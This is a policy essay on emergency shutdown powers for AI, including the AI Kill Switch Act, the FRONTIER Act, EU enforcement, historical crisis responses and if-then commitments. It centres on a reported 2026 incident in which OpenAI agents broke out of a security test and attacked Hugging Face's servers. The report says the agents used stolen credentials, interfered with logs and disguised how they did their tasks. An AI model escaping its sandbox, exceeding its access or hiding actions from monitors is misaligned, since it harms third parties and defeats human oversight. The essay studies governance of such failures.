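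So far the Commission has only requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Commission found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary accounts of their incidents inadequate and asked both for more detail, but had not found a breach or imposed a penalty. The Commission's AI Office has the authority to act but may not have enough people to use it. It has 145 staff, with 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its safety team.

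### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to fill the gap in federal law. In *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a news report on his office's website, Lieu says the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 U.S. House bill, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security authority to act. It would apply to any company that operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, offers that technology to others, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that run or offer such systems only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

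Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to write rules requiring these companies to keep the ability to stop a system running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut it down. A company would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Four kinds of event count:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
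- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a mechanism for monitoring it or shutting it down;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The bill tells the Secretary to consider graduated measures when writing the rules. A company might first slow a system down or limit its computing power, then disable a particular capability, and finally suspend the system or shut it down. It could also move work that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version, which would limit the harm to customers.

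If the Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, decides that a covered incident has occurred, he can order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied, which the department then checks. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Asking him to reconsider does not suspend the order, and if he does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused.

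The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for breaking the provisions on emergency orders. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $20 million is about fifteen times what it earns from the system in a day. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in about $110 million a day, so it could defy the order and lose less than a fifth of its revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would cost the same company $1.2 billion, as much as 60 days of the American penalty. The bill also lets the Secretary refer a case to the Attorney General, who can ask a court to enforce the order.

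The engineer with the falsified records could use this law if her employer were large enough, because hiding actions from a monitoring mechanism is a covered incident. If her managers refused to withdraw the model, the Secretary could make them. If the company had already published the weights, he could still order it to stop its own copies, but the order would not apply to most others running the model, because they would not be covered companies. The emergency power applies only to the company where the incident occurred, so he could not use it to stop a rival's similar model.

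### Would the bill have covered Hugging Face?

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises two doubts about whether the bill would cover the attack. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began inside a test. The bill is also aimed at systems that companies offer to others, and OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage.

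The first doubt is justified, though the bill's wording leaves room for argument. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, and the environment was no longer controlled once the agents were on the public internet, using stolen credentials on another company's servers. A government lawyer could therefore argue, as the Commission official did about the AI Act, that the incident had moved outside the test. OpenAI's lawyer could answer that the agents were still trying to complete ExploitGym when they attacked, and that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

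Some exclusion for tests makes sense because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to study it. If every deception in a laboratory counted as an incident, they would have to report constantly, and the easiest way to report less would be to test less. But this justifies excluding only the behaviour a test is designed to provoke. California's law has a narrower exclusion for models that deceive their developers, which applies only if the evaluation was designed to elicit that behaviour. ExploitGym was designed to test whether agents could exploit security flaws inside the sandbox, not whether they would leave it.

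The second doubt is partly mistaken. The bill's requirement of offering technology to others applies to the company, and the bill defines the technology itself only by how much computing went into it. If OpenAI qualified because of its commercial products, an order covering its technology might extend to an internal model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, also took part in the attack.

The revenue test may also exclude new models, because it counts money from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If each model is a separate technology, one launched in 2026 earned nothing in 2025 and doesn't qualify, however much its developer earned from older models. The bill would then not cover GPT-5.6 Sol or most other new models in their first year, when people know least about them. The problem disappears if "technology" means a whole family of products. The Secretary would have to update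 the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology by rule within 90 days, and could settle the point then. Congress could settle it more safely by counting a developer's total revenue from AI.

The bill fits the incident poorly, partly because it was not written in response to it. The copy on Lieu's website has a printing date of 13 July, the last day of the attack. Hugging Face did not announce the break-in until three days later, and OpenAI did not admit responsibility until 21 July. The incident gave Lieu and Moran a strong example for a bill they already had.

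Even a bill that clearly covered the incident would not have prevented it, because OpenAI would have had 15 days to report. If the duty to report had begun on 27 June, the deadline would have been 12 July, the second day of the attack. If it had begun on 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken over Artifactory, the deadline would have been 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Fifteen days is too long when agents can go from a sandbox to another company's servers in four or five days, though it may be long enough to write a careful report about a chatbot's misbehaviour.

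The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November and had not become law by December. Lieu, the newly elected chair of the House Democratic Caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. After that, its supporters would have to introduce it again.

### Rival proposals

Other members of Congress want different powers, or a different trigger for using them.

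| Proposal | Power it would create | When it would apply | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a system | After a covered incident | In a House committee on 26 November |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development | When the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced 23 July; one sponsor was rewriting it in November |
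| Stop Rogue AI Act | None; a standards agency would write guidelines for tracking and controlling agents | – | Announced 9 September |
| Sanders–Casar ban | A permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence | When a system meets the definition | Announced 3 September |

The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, covers much more than shutdowns. It would require developers of the most capable models to disclose details about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a new under secretary of commerce would license the reviewers, and that companies that defied the government could face civil or criminal penalties.

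Its emergency power suits a warning better than Lieu's because it applies to development as well as deployed systems, so it could plausibly cover an internal prototype, and because the Commerce Secretary could act on a serious risk without waiting for an incident. But the risk must be "imminent". In the invented timeline used earlier, the response window closed in month 14, but the first mass harm came in month 30. A judge might well think that a catastrophe thirty months away was not imminent, and by the time it was, no order would help. A trigger based on the last date for a useful response would avoid this problem, although officials would have to estimate that date.

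The bill would also weaken other authorities. As introduced, it would prevent states from placing new obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Lieu opposes a federal standard that stops states from going further. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws, and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. If only Washington can act and the administration is unwilling, no other authority can respond to a warning. Developers would prefer a single set of rules to fifty, but having more than one regulator reduces reliance on any one official's judgement.

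Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban companies from developing or deploying AI systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that could dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the US government. The ban wouldn't depend on a warning, so no one would have to find a response in time. But someone would have to recognize when a system was approaching the prohibited capabilities, and developers would have reason to deny that theirs was. The July agents probably fell short of the definition, so the ban would have left OpenAI free to run the test.

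The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would help in a less obvious way, through guidelines on how to track agents and verify who built them. Hugging Face needed such guidelines on 13 July, when it was watching agents whose owner it couldn't identify.

### Unable or unwilling

In July, Homeland Security could not order a shutdown, because Congress had not given it the power. That excuses the department but not Congress.

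Some of the people who could change the law were openly unwilling to. President Trump dismissed the AI companies' own calls for a slowdown, writing on 14 September that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax. If he is right, the government has little need for emergency powers. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, made the more limited objection that Congress cannot rush AI legislation, and the uncertain wording of Lieu's bill supports his point. But the House had only one working week left before a recess that lasted until after the midterm elections, so in practice taking more time meant doing nothing until November.

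Democrats won both chambers in the elections and will take control in January. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest in AI safety rules but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. Even if Congress wants to grant the power to act, the president may oppose it.

People can also oppose the power because it could be abused, however likely they think a catastrophe is. An official who can switch off a company's main product in an afternoon could do so because the company's owner had offended the president. Lieu's bill offers some protection, since the Secretary must consult two other officials, act proportionately and report to Congress, and a court can review the order. But the order remains in force while the company appeals to the Secretary, because suspending it would defeat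 the purpose of an emergency power. A better safeguard might be to let the first order last only a few days unless a judge extends it, which would allow enough time to stop an escaped agent without ruining a large company.

How an actor used the powers it already had can help distinguish inability from unwillingness. The Commerce Department delayed Anthropic's models, which suggests that it was willing to act when it thought the danger was serious. The European Commission sent questions four weeks after it gained the power to do so, while lawyers disputed whether it could do more. Sam Altman declined Hawley's invitation to testify at the Senate hearing on 30 September. A Senate committee can subpoena witnesses, so a gap in the law didn't cause his absence.

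OpenAI had all the authority it needed on 27 June and still missed its chance to act. A law giving the same power to an official in Washington would have helped only if the official had learned of the alert and understood it better than the company's staff did. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, worried that many such incidents never become public. At the same hearing, Chris Painter of METR testified that the agents had tried to interfere with logs and disguise how they completed their tasks. An institution that depends on developers' reports can act only on what the developers have noticed.

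On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on what they called superintelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor who reported to someone outside the company might have caught the June alert. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company could ignore its auditor without breaking the law. The accord shows some willingness to act but gives no one the authority to compel action, and that willingness could disappear when obeying the auditor becomes expensive.

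At the Senate hearing a day later, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, said that the recent incidents "are our warning shots". Under the actionability criterion he was right about the July incident, because OpenAI could shut down its own model. The Department of Homeland Security had evidence of danger from the same incident but no authority to order a response. The senators could at least decide whether the department should have that authority in future incidents.

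### Beyond one country's laws

Punto Informatico reports that AI agents from several developers have attacked companies and websites in Europe, Australia and the United States. If an agent running on a server in California breaks into a system in Sydney, the Australian government can protect the system, complain to Washington or go to court, but it cannot directly switch off the agent. Nuclear power already had an international agency when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, but AI has no equivalent body that could send inspectors to a developer, let alone order it to stop.

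Some senators see this as a reason for the United States not to restrain itself. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, told the hearing, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, thought policymakers were caught "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put the country at a disadvantage. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted the premise and asked why a government that severely restricts the internet and social media would let rogue agents loose in its tightly controlled economy.

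Gallego's argument gives more reason to expect that Beijing would stop an agent that was causing trouble inside China. It is less relevant to whether China would slow the development of more capable models, which was Ernst's concern. Ernst's objection therefore applies strongly to the Sanders–Casar ban, which would halt American work indefinitely while Chinese companies might continue. It is much weaker against Lieu's bill, which would require a single company to stop or slow a system that had already escaped its control. That would give rivals little advantage, and American companies and their customers would be among the first to benefit.

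The United States and China have made a small start on sharing information. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) uses the American name for the dialogue, while China's statement the next day called it the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. The governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

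Such a channel could shorten the period in which a victim doesn't know whom to call. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face took a week after the attack ended to realise that they were investigating the same agents, although both companies operate in the United States and one was a customer of the other. If the agents had belonged to a Chinese developer, Hugging Face would have had no obvious person to ask, and American officials might have mistaken the attack for deliberate espionage. With the channel, American officials could send Beijing the details and ask whose agents these were. Beijing could then decide whether to order the developer to stop them.

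## Does a crisis need a ready remedy, or can it produce one?

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran already had a draft of their kill-switch bill when OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and they introduced it two days later. People who study policy often say that crises lead to laws this way, because officials under pressure reach for whatever someone has already drafted. If so, a warning that arrives before anyone has worked out a response will probably change little, however alarming it is. If people can invent a response after the shock, though, the warning only has to leave them enough time to do it.

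### Three streams and a window

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of the first view in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on years of interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described government as three largely separate streams. The problem stream contains the issues that officials think need action, usually because of a disaster, a worrying statistic or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, civil servants, academics and congressional staff draft and debate proposals, discarding those that seem unworkable, too expensive or unacceptable to the public. The politics stream consists of elections, changes in the national mood and pressure from interest groups.

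A policy window is the short period in which the three streams come together. Someone has to join them, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They may promote a proposal for years while they wait for a problem to attach it to. The window closes when officials feel they have dealt with the matter, the public loses interest, or the people in power change. A frightening event can get an issue discussed, but Kingdon thought officials were much less likely to reach a decision if no workable proposal was available.

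Kingdon requires only that a proposal exist before the policy window closes, whereas the actionability criterion requires a known response at the moment of the event. A warning that nobody could act on in July may still lead to a law if somebody drafts a good one by October and politicians are still paying attention.

When ChatGPT was released in November 2022, European legislators were already debating the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, so they could add rules for general-purpose models to it. Governments had no draft treaty to amend, and those that met at Bletchley Park in Britain a year later signed only a non-binding declaration. But a treaty is harder to agree than a European law, so the lack of a draft can't fully explain the difference.

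### Treaties with a head start

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry resisted regulation for a decade. In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring, and in September 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Governments have since tightened the protocol and phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

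Much of the work came before the discovery of the ozone hole. The United Nations Environment Programme had been bringing negotiators together for years, and in March 1985, two months before the scientists published, governments signed a framework convention. It set no limits on CFCs, but it gave governments a procedure for adding them.

DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had identified promising substitutes in the 1970s, but it dropped most of the research around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely and the substitutes would have cost more than CFCs. In 1986 it said it could bring them to market in about five years if there were demand, and it came out in favour of international limits. Factories began making the main replacement for refrigerators around 1990, after the protocol was in force. Because chemists knew of substitutes that nobody could yet buy, negotiators started with partial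 cuts and scheduled later reviews. The prospect of the cuts gave companies a reason to build the factories.

The case is also a less clear example of a warning shot than it looks. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later argued that the ozone hole had little influence on the talks because scientists could not yet explain it. If he was right, the negotiators were mostly responding to the 1974 theory.

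Chernobyl fits the claim better. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. On 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two binding conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on helping after it. The Soviet Union was already a member of the IAEA, which had lawyers who could draft treaties and nuclear experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted. The agency had also published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so experts could draft the conventions in less than a month.

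Both conventions deal with what governments do after an accident, and neither made another meltdown less likely. They were ready in 1986, but they were also the easier response. Soviet engineers altered their other reactors of the same design, but governments did not agree on a binding convention on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994.

The IAEA and the existing conventions did not guarantee that another major accident would lead to new binding agreements. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top rating on the international scale as Chernobyl, but the IAEA's members adopted only a non-binding action plan.

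### Remedies made afterwards

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation and killed nobody at the time, but about 140,000 people left their homes. American power companies had no shared body for inspecting one another's plants, but by December they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which wrote operating standards, inspected every plant and compared their performance. After Chernobyl, operators around the world copied the institute.

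The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US power companies set up nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, is the best evidence that a crisis can produce a remedy. Nobody had a plan for such a body on the day of the accident, but the US Navy had been inspecting its nuclear submarines for years, and the institute's first head was a retired admiral who had commanded one. The companies could build it so quickly because they owned the plants and needed no law or treaty to open them to inspectors. They also had a strong motive, since another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

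Three Mile Island produced no international agreement. The harm stayed in Pennsylvania, and American regulators could correct the faults in their own rules.

The evidence from epidemics is more mixed. In 2005, two years after the SARS outbreak, governments revised the International Health Regulations, which set out what countries must report to the World Health Organization (WHO). They had asked for a revision in 1995 but made slow progress until SARS prompted them to finish. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 led to no new treaty, although the WHO had declared an emergency very late and experts called for better coordination. It did prompt governments and foundations to set up a fund for epidemic vaccines, which later supported several COVID-19 vaccines.

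COVID-19 produced a technical remedy much faster than a political one. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and British regulators approved a vaccine that December, after researchers had worked on the underlying technology for decades. Governments agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and adopted it in May 2025, without the United States. The treaty has no power of enforcement and leaves the rules on sharing pathogens for later.

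They also left alone gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more lethal or infectious in order to study them, although many people suspected it of having caused the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares point out, in their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, that few researchers do the most dangerous work and that banning it would have had few downsides. Scientists still dispute whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, but Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance should have been enough to justify a ban. As of August 2025 there was no global ban, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding the research.

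A remedy was available in this case. The American government had already paused funding for some of these experiments between 2014 and 2017, so officials knew how to do it. But they did not agree on what had caused the pandemic, and the argument over its origin had become political.

In the comments on the 2022 post by So8res, Kaj Sotala offered a different explanation for why some bans succeed, recalling the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that it is easy to ban things nobody much wants. Chemical weapons were not very useful in modern war, and CFCs had good substitutes. Another commenter added that AI research is far more useful and profitable than most of the technologies governments have failed to ban. This would make AI hard to ban even if a treaty were ready to sign. Gain-of-function research doesn't fit Sandberg's rule well, since hardly anyone wants it and most governments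 still haven't banned it. A third commenter thought that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons was probably harder than banning gain-of-function research. Governments may therefore fail at an easier task and manage a harder one, so their failure to ban gain-of-function research after COVID-19 is limited evidence about AI.

### What the cases can and can't show

Five conditions seem to favour an international agreement after a crisis: an institution that can convene governments, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments with similar interests, and an existing solution. Chernobyl met all five for the two conventions adopted soon afterwards. Three Mile Island did no harm abroad, and COVID-19 had no clear cause and governments' interests differed.

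The list is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and six cases are too few to establish which conditions matter. The conditions also overlap, since DuPont's change of mind about CFCs was part of both the solution and the politics. The cases are not typical either, because people who write about AI governance return to crises that are well documented, began at a definite time and had different outcomes. Alarming events that led to nothing and are now forgotten are missing. Hindsight is also a problem, because somebody has usually drafted a proposal before a crisis, and historians remember the draft when it succeeds.

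The time each response took is easier to establish.

| Warning | Response | Months between them |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Conventions on notification and assistance | 5 |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Industry inspection body | 9 |
| COVID-19, January 2020 | First fully tested vaccine approved | 11 |
| SARS, March 2003 | Revised health regulations | 26 |
| Ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol | 28 |
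| COVID-19, January 2020 | Pandemic treaty | 64 |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on nuclear safety | 98 |

These figures measure the time to agreement or approval, and most of the measures took effect later. Only the first three responses would have met the 14-month deadline in the invented timeline used earlier. One came from companies acting on their own property and another from laboratories with decades of research behind them. The two conventions met it by not regulating the reactors themselves. International limits on the dangerous activity itself all took more than two years, even for CFCs, where governments had a head start.

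### Counting disasters

Statistics on natural disasters avoid the problem of picking famous cases. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) tested whether countries improve their policies after floods, storms, earthquakes and similar events. They compared 85 countries that had joined a 2005 United Nations plan, under which governments graded their own progress on 22 activities from 1 (minor) to 5 (comprehensive). They measured policy change as a country's average grade for 2011–2015 minus its average for 2007–2011. They also looked at how many disasters each country had between 2007 and 2011, how many people these killed or affected, and how much damage they did, relative to what was normal for that country.

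About three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement and about a fifth reported a decline, but these changes had only a very weak, slightly negative correlation with disasters. Japan's economic losses were 3.4 times their long-term average, largely because of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, but it reported no change. Chile's losses were about 5.5 times their average, and its grade rose by 0.85, the second-largest gain among the 85 countries. The result held when the researchers allowed for countries' incomes, types of disaster and starting grades.

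One weakness is that the countries graded themselves. Another is that the baseline grades come from the same years as the disasters, so if a flood in 2008 prompted a reform by 2010, part of the improvement would already be in the baseline. This makes the design better at detecting slow reforms than the fast ones that people who hope for warning shots expect.

The finding still poses a problem for the view that a ready remedy is enough. All of these governments had the same list of recommended measures before the disasters. Most made some progress on it, but those that had worse disasters did not make more progress.

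A later study, *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022), found more of an effect. It matched 673 disasters with 3,604 measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019, such as flood defences and evacuation plans. Cities in regions with larger economic losses took more measures against the type of disaster that had just happened, but only in countries with stable politics or with officials appointed on merit. Deaths had few effects. Recent disasters prompted more action than older ones, which is consistent with Kingdon's closing window.

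Of the measures, 47% targeted a type of disaster that had recently struck the region, and only 17% targeted one that had not. Cities where disasters were more frequent took fewer measures against types that had not recently struck. This matters for AI because a warning shot is evidence of a danger larger than the event itself. Building a stronger sandbox after an agent escapes from a test, as OpenAI did, is a sensible response, like raising a flood wall after a flood. But people worry most about a more capable model that nobody can contain, and this evidence suggests that they are least likely to prepare for that type of danger. The comparison is loose, since cities that report to an environmental charity are not typical even of cities.

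### The wrong remedy

Some policy entrepreneurs who are waiting for a problem that suits their proposal will attach it to one that doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares give the invasion of Iraq as an example. Some members of the American government already wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and in 1998 Congress had made it official policy to support his removal. Terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan attacked the United States on 11 September 2001, and eighteen months later the United States invaded Iraq. The commission that investigated the attacks found no evidence that Iraq had helped carry them out.

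Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome a ban on superintelligence if a minor disaster involving a fairly stupid AI gave politicians an excuse to pass one, and they urge people in governments to be ready. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a distant fantasy would see that ban as the wrong remedy, much as critics of the Iraq war see the invasion. Whether a remedy is the wrong one depends on which danger the event is evidence for, and people disagree about that before any event happens.

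The opposite mistake would be to answer an AI disaster with more AI, as the companies do in Yudkowsky and Soares's bioweapon story. People were already making a version of this argument in 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, cites company president Greg Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period in which advanced AI can help people secure important systems before attackers have equally good tools.

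This is a reasonable response to hacking. Hugging Face's staff needed an AI model to analyse the logs of the attack on the company. But the response doesn't help when a developer has lost control of its model, and it increases that danger if it persuades developers to build stronger models sooner. The July attack was evidence of both problems, so each side can cite it.

A remedy can also benefit the company proposing it. After the attack, OpenAI sought a California rule requiring developers to notify organisations that their models had broken into. Fortune (2026) reports one expert's view that the request might help prevent a catastrophe but might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Lehane's article partly answers this concern, since he wants federal safety rules to apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories with the most capable systems. The notification rule would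 also have been useful in July, when Hugging Face could not tell who was attacking it. A company's interest in a measure, such as DuPont's in limits on CFCs, is a reason to read the details carefully, but it doesn't show that the measure is wrong.

### July to December 2026

Lehane published his article on 9 September, seven weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility, and wrote that the policy window was open "for now". He asked Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned, and said that because of the recent jump in capabilities, OpenAI now supported some California bills it had not endorsed before.

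Four California bills, already in progress when the opportunity to legislate arose, were ready in the sense that the legislature had passed them and the governor had only to sign. Two would set rules for organisations that audit or assess AI systems, one concerns children who use companion chatbots, and one would make suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. These may all be good laws, but only the two about auditing have much to do with an agent that breaks out of a test.

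Many other responses were further along than the public debate suggested.

| Response | State when the break-in became public | State by late November |
|---|---|---|
| California's disclosure law | In force | In force |
| New York's frontier AI law | Passed | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Shutdown powers for Homeland Security | Drafted, not yet introduced | In a House committee |
| Federal audits and incident reports | Draft bill from June | Sponsors still revising it |
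| White House accord | Not written | Signed in September, voluntary |
| Tools for slowing AI development everywhere | Did not exist | Did not exist in any agreed form |

Congress already had many draft bills. One bill from April combined more than twenty earlier proposals, according to Broadband Breakfast. Saxena counted eleven AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer, none of which had reached the floor by 17 September. That week, Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on an existing bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes OpenAI's support for one part of the June proposal. Several states already had laws with set dates. Illinois, for example, will require annual independent audits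 from 2028 (Tam, *United States*).

The federal bills lacked the politics stream, and the November elections may have supplied part of it. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the new Congress does not meet until January 2027, nearly six months after OpenAI's admission, and the president who dismissed the case for strong regulation will still be in office.

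Without waiting for Congress, voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. People have good reasons to object to data centres, including electricity bills and water use, and many of these voters were probably thinking only of those. The measures are a poor response to the July attack. They might slow the industry slightly by making computing power scarcer, but they don't affect a company's existing servers, where the agents were running. They were popular and easy to put on a ballot, and nobody had prepared a ballot measure about sandboxes.

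The last row of the table differs from the others because the policy stream had little in it. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories warn that AI companies believe they could be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They say that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow everyone together. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

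The AI workers who signed the statement don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said they wanted the option of a slowdown rather than a pause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signed statement appeared a week after OpenAI's admission, but it doesn't mention the attack, and Anthropic had called for similar tools in June. The attack probably helped the statement get attention.

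Nate Soares thought the statement was much too soft. He objected that "security measures" and "oversight", two of the things it says people may need time for, would be useless against an AI that was rapidly improving itself. If he is right, buying time helps only if people use it to stop. The statement leaves that possibility open. Its vagueness is part of why so many people could sign it, since people who disagree about whether to slow down can still agree to find out how. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter, agreed with much of Soares's criticism but defended the compromise.

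Working out how to slow AI development would take time. A government that agreed to a slowdown would have to know how much computing power others were using, recognise a large training run in another country, and decide what counts as too fast. Researchers have already drafted an international agreement that would start in stages and include ways of locating AI chips, but no government has tested these methods against another that wanted to cheat. One OpenAI signatory pointed out that companies in the United States could face antitrust problems if they agreed among themselves to go slower.

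In September a group of state legislators called on all the leading AI laboratories to set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing immediately, without waiting for Washington, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The American nuclear companies did something like this within nine months of Three Mile Island. But they agreed to inspections, which made each plant somewhat more expensive to run and left every company free to keep selling electricity. A pacing agreement would ask AI companies to hold back their product while rivals that had not signed, some of them in China, carried on.

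## Can the response be agreed before the warning comes?

The state legislators who wrote to the AI laboratories in September 2026 were asking rivals to agree on a slower pace after the warning had come, when each company could estimate how much it would lose by slowing down. A developer can also promise its response earlier, while the danger is hypothetical and nobody knows which developer will meet it first. In an if-then commitment, for example, a developer promises to take a stated measure if it observes a stated trigger.

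### How an if-then commitment works

Holden Karnofsky helped to develop the idea in 2023 with METR, the organisation that later investigated the Hugging Face attack. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay deploying or developing the model until they are. Karnofsky credits another paper with the name "if-then commitments". He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

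His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is a model whose advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person he has in mind has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Once a model crosses the tripwire, its developer may offer it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

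That default makes the warning actionable without a technical fix, because keeping a model off the market doesn't require knowing how to prevent jailbreaks.

A commitment like this needs a trigger that people can observe, a stated measure, someone bound to carry it out, and someone else to check that they do. Agreeing on the response in advance also saves time. In the invented timeline used earlier, a legislature needed eight months to decide on a law and three to enforce it, so it had to start by month 3 of a 14-month window. If it had already passed a law that would take effect once officials confirmed a trigger, the officials would have had until month 11 to confirm it.

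People who disagree about the danger can sign the same commitment. Those who expect the capability next year think it will soon force developers to improve their safeguards, while those who think the capability will never arrive expect to pay for little more than some testing.

The trigger is harder to observe than the example suggests. The ideal test would give novices a model and some equipment and see whether they could build a weapon, but nobody could responsibly run it. Researchers could instead give novices similar laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, but that is slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play a future AI over a messaging service, to find out where advice helps most. Mostly they ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, but answering these is far easier than advising a real attacker. A model that does badly on the questions is probably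 a long way from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be close. Karnofsky proposes leaving a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when tests suggest the capability is near.

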